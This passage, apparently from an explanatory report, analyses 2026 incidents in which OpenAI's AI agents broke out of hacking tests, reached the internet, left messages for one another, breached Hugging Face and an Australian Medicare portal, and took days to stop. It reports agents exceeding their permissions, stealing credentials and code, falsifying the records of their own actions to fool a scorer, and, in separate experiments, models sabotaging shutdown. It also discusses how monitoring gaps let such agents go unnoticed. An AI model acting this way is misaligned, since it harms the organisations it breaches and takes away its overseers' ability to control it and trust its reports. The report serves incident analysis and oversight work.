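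| Broke into more of OpenAI's systems | 19 July | 19 July, 12:03 | 19 July, from 17:37 | OpenAI |
| Reached the internet from a training run | 20 September | Apparently within a day | Apparently within a day | OpenAI |

### The earlier warnings

OpenAI could have stopped the agents weeks before they reached Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, around 26 May one of its teams saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a day after agents had gained administrator access to a shared server, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking tests but advised that nobody needed to stop them. The agents carried on for another week, until they overloaded the server and it went down. On 5 July staff discovered how much control the agents had, took the server offline and cancelled the agents' credentials.

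In June, staff noticed the activity within a day but made the wrong decision about how to respond. The alert may not have looked urgent because a hacking test is expected to produce suspicious activity. Nobody seems to have had all the information. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise that the agents were leaving each other messages, although one team had seen this in May and the on-call staff had seen it in June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

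Taking the server offline worked only briefly. OpenAI rebuilt it without the agents' messages and restarted the tests on 7 July. Just after midnight, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online, agents were on the internet again. By that afternoon they had a new message board. Some of them came from a research model that OpenAI had trained while the old board existed, so wiping the server probably didn't remove their habit of leaving messages.

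### Who stopped the attack

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents attacking Hugging Face stopped at the same moment. By early that morning, all eleven that METR's analysis ranked as the main coordinators had stopped. METR thinks an outside process probably killed them, but doesn't know what it was. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the attack for another eight days, so presumably no one stopped them to protect Hugging Face.

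Hugging Face deliberately locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Three days later, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company said it had detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. Barak and Edelman expected people to have this kind of help.

The lockout worked, but it came late. The agents had gone from one Hugging Face machine to administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. Hugging Face estimates that they spent roughly two and a half days inside its systems, and by the end they had downloaded four private code repositories. Revoking their access didn't get that code back. Hugging Face could keep the agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop them running.

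The agents reacted to the lockout somewhat as Mary the elephant did to the kinked hose. METR quotes or paraphrases the reasoning of three of them. One thought the error message meant maintenance or an overloaded service, and decided to wait until it recovered. Another considered making itself a new access key, then waited too. The third told the others that its key no longer worked and that this line of attack was over. These agents had just broken into a well-defended company, yet at least one of them didn't recognise that somebody was shutting it out. Three examples don't show how the rest behaved, though, and most of the coordinators had already stopped.

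### Eleven days to notice, five hours to act

On 17 July OpenAI, as an ordinary customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It didn't yet know that its own agents were responsible. At 12:03 on 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI. Staff traced it to the hacking tests and began stopping them at 17:37. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack.

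The alert came about eleven and a half days after agents got back on the internet at 00:06 on 8 July. The first stop followed about five and a half hours later, so noticing took roughly fifty times as long as responding.

In five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. An agent that wanted to avoid being stopped could have looked for a way to use those credentials against the people watching it. One agent finished its assigned task three minutes before staff began stopping the tests.

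OpenAI took longer to stop all work involving the research model's family than to stop the tests. It reported on 23 July that all of this work had stopped, but then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the first stop. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this version resisted. It was getting little use, and OpenAI seems to have overlooked it. The company is now building tools that can find and halt tests across all its systems.

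On 19 July a different model, in a separate test, regained administrator access by using material that earlier agents had stored. So the people cleaning up had to remove both the agents and what they had left behind. Early on 20 July they deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages.

### A slower discovery and a faster one

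The longest known delay began on 18 June, when an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI knew about this in August, at least six weeks later, and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after it happened. OpenAI could have stopped the agent at any time, but for weeks it didn't know it had a reason to.

OpenAI discovered the September incident much faster. On 20 September, an agent in a training run gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped the run and paused its other work with its most capable models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. That means the pause also began on 20 September, so OpenAI seems to have noticed and acted within about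 a day. The monitoring it added after July may have helped, though one quick discovery is weak evidence that the next will be quick too.

Some tests end whether or not anyone notices a problem. According to OpenAI's account of outside evaluations, its GPT-5.6 Sol model made a server reachable from the internet without permission during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. The setup didn't work, and the server disappeared when the test ended. A scheduled end protects people just as the nightly shutdown of the waterworks does, but only from what the agent would have done afterwards. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did most of their damage in less than a day.

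These delays come only from incidents that somebody eventually discovered, so they probably understate the problem. Since July, OpenAI has been reviewing its models' past activity and has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised actions by its agents, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). That review wouldn't find incidents that left no trace in the logs.

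### Pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Despite the cost of stopping, two of the leading AI companies halted some of their own work in 2026.

| Company and time | Length | What stopped | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July attack | Two weeks | Reinforcement learning for the latest models it meant to release | Smaller training runs and tests first, then the largest planned run on 28 August |
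| Anthropic, summer | Several weeks for the training | Reinforcement learning in riskier environments, and outside cybersecurity tests | Training, after the pause |
| OpenAI, from 20 September | 11 days | Training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Training and internal use on 1 October |

OpenAI's first pause was a response to both the attack and early evidence that Astra, its next model, might reach the highest risk level for hacking in OpenAI's safety rules, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. When OpenAI resumed smaller runs, it kept its largest planned run on hold while it collected more evidence that its safeguards worked, as Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the restart date for that run.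 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own pause in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The pauses cost money. OpenAI writes that meeting its new security standards has "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". That it paused anyway counts against the view that competition makes stopping impossible. But the pauses were short and mostly affected training and testing, not products that hospitals or banks rely on. OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue.

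The first pause didn't prevent another escape on 20 September, about three weeks after the largest run had restarted. During the second pause, OpenAI set teams of AI agents to attack its defences, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. The company says it fixed these flaws before resuming. It also says it found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but that doesn't rule out a harder route that a more capable agent could find.

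### Agents that weren't hiding from people

The agents in July made little effort to avoid the people who could stop them. They did try to deceive somebody, but it was the automated scorer that they expected to check their work. METR found that they studied how to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts it examined contained small successful attempts. OpenAI likewise found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. (METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and warns that they made mistakes.)

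This makes the slow discovery more worrying. The agents crashed a server and then posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, yet OpenAI took eleven and a half days to notice that they were back on the internet. An opponent that wanted to stay hidden could presumably take longer to find. According to The Straits Times, in October METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a flaw in OpenAI's systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has fixed all the flaws that affected the safeguards on its released models, but the two organisations haven't verified this.

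Better monitoring could remove much of the delay. OpenAI estimates that the system it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face, and more than nine days before the actual alert. It made this estimate after studying the attack. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of spotting suspicious activity, and expects them to pause the work if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. An hour would have been fast enough in July, when the agents took up to 13 hours to spread through Hugging Face. The same rule would probably have stopped the tests in June, because staff are expected to pause when they are unsure.

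The AI systems in these incidents hardly resisted being stopped, but resistance can occur. In experiments, some language models have sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, sometimes despite an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown. How often they do this depends heavily on the model and the wording of the instructions. Models are also becoming more persistent. OpenAI writes that earlier models stopped when they hit a restriction, whereas a newer one, built for long tasks, often kept looking for a way around it. One of the outside investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, calls the July attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

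The cuts worked largely because the agents depended on OpenAI's computers. The agents left small programs on Hugging Face's machines, but those programs only carried out instructions written by models running at OpenAI. OpenAI's report mentions no model copying itself to other hardware. Even so, the company needed ten days to find the last version running on its own machines. If a model had copied itself elsewhere, OpenAI would have had to search computers it didn't own and couldn't switch off.
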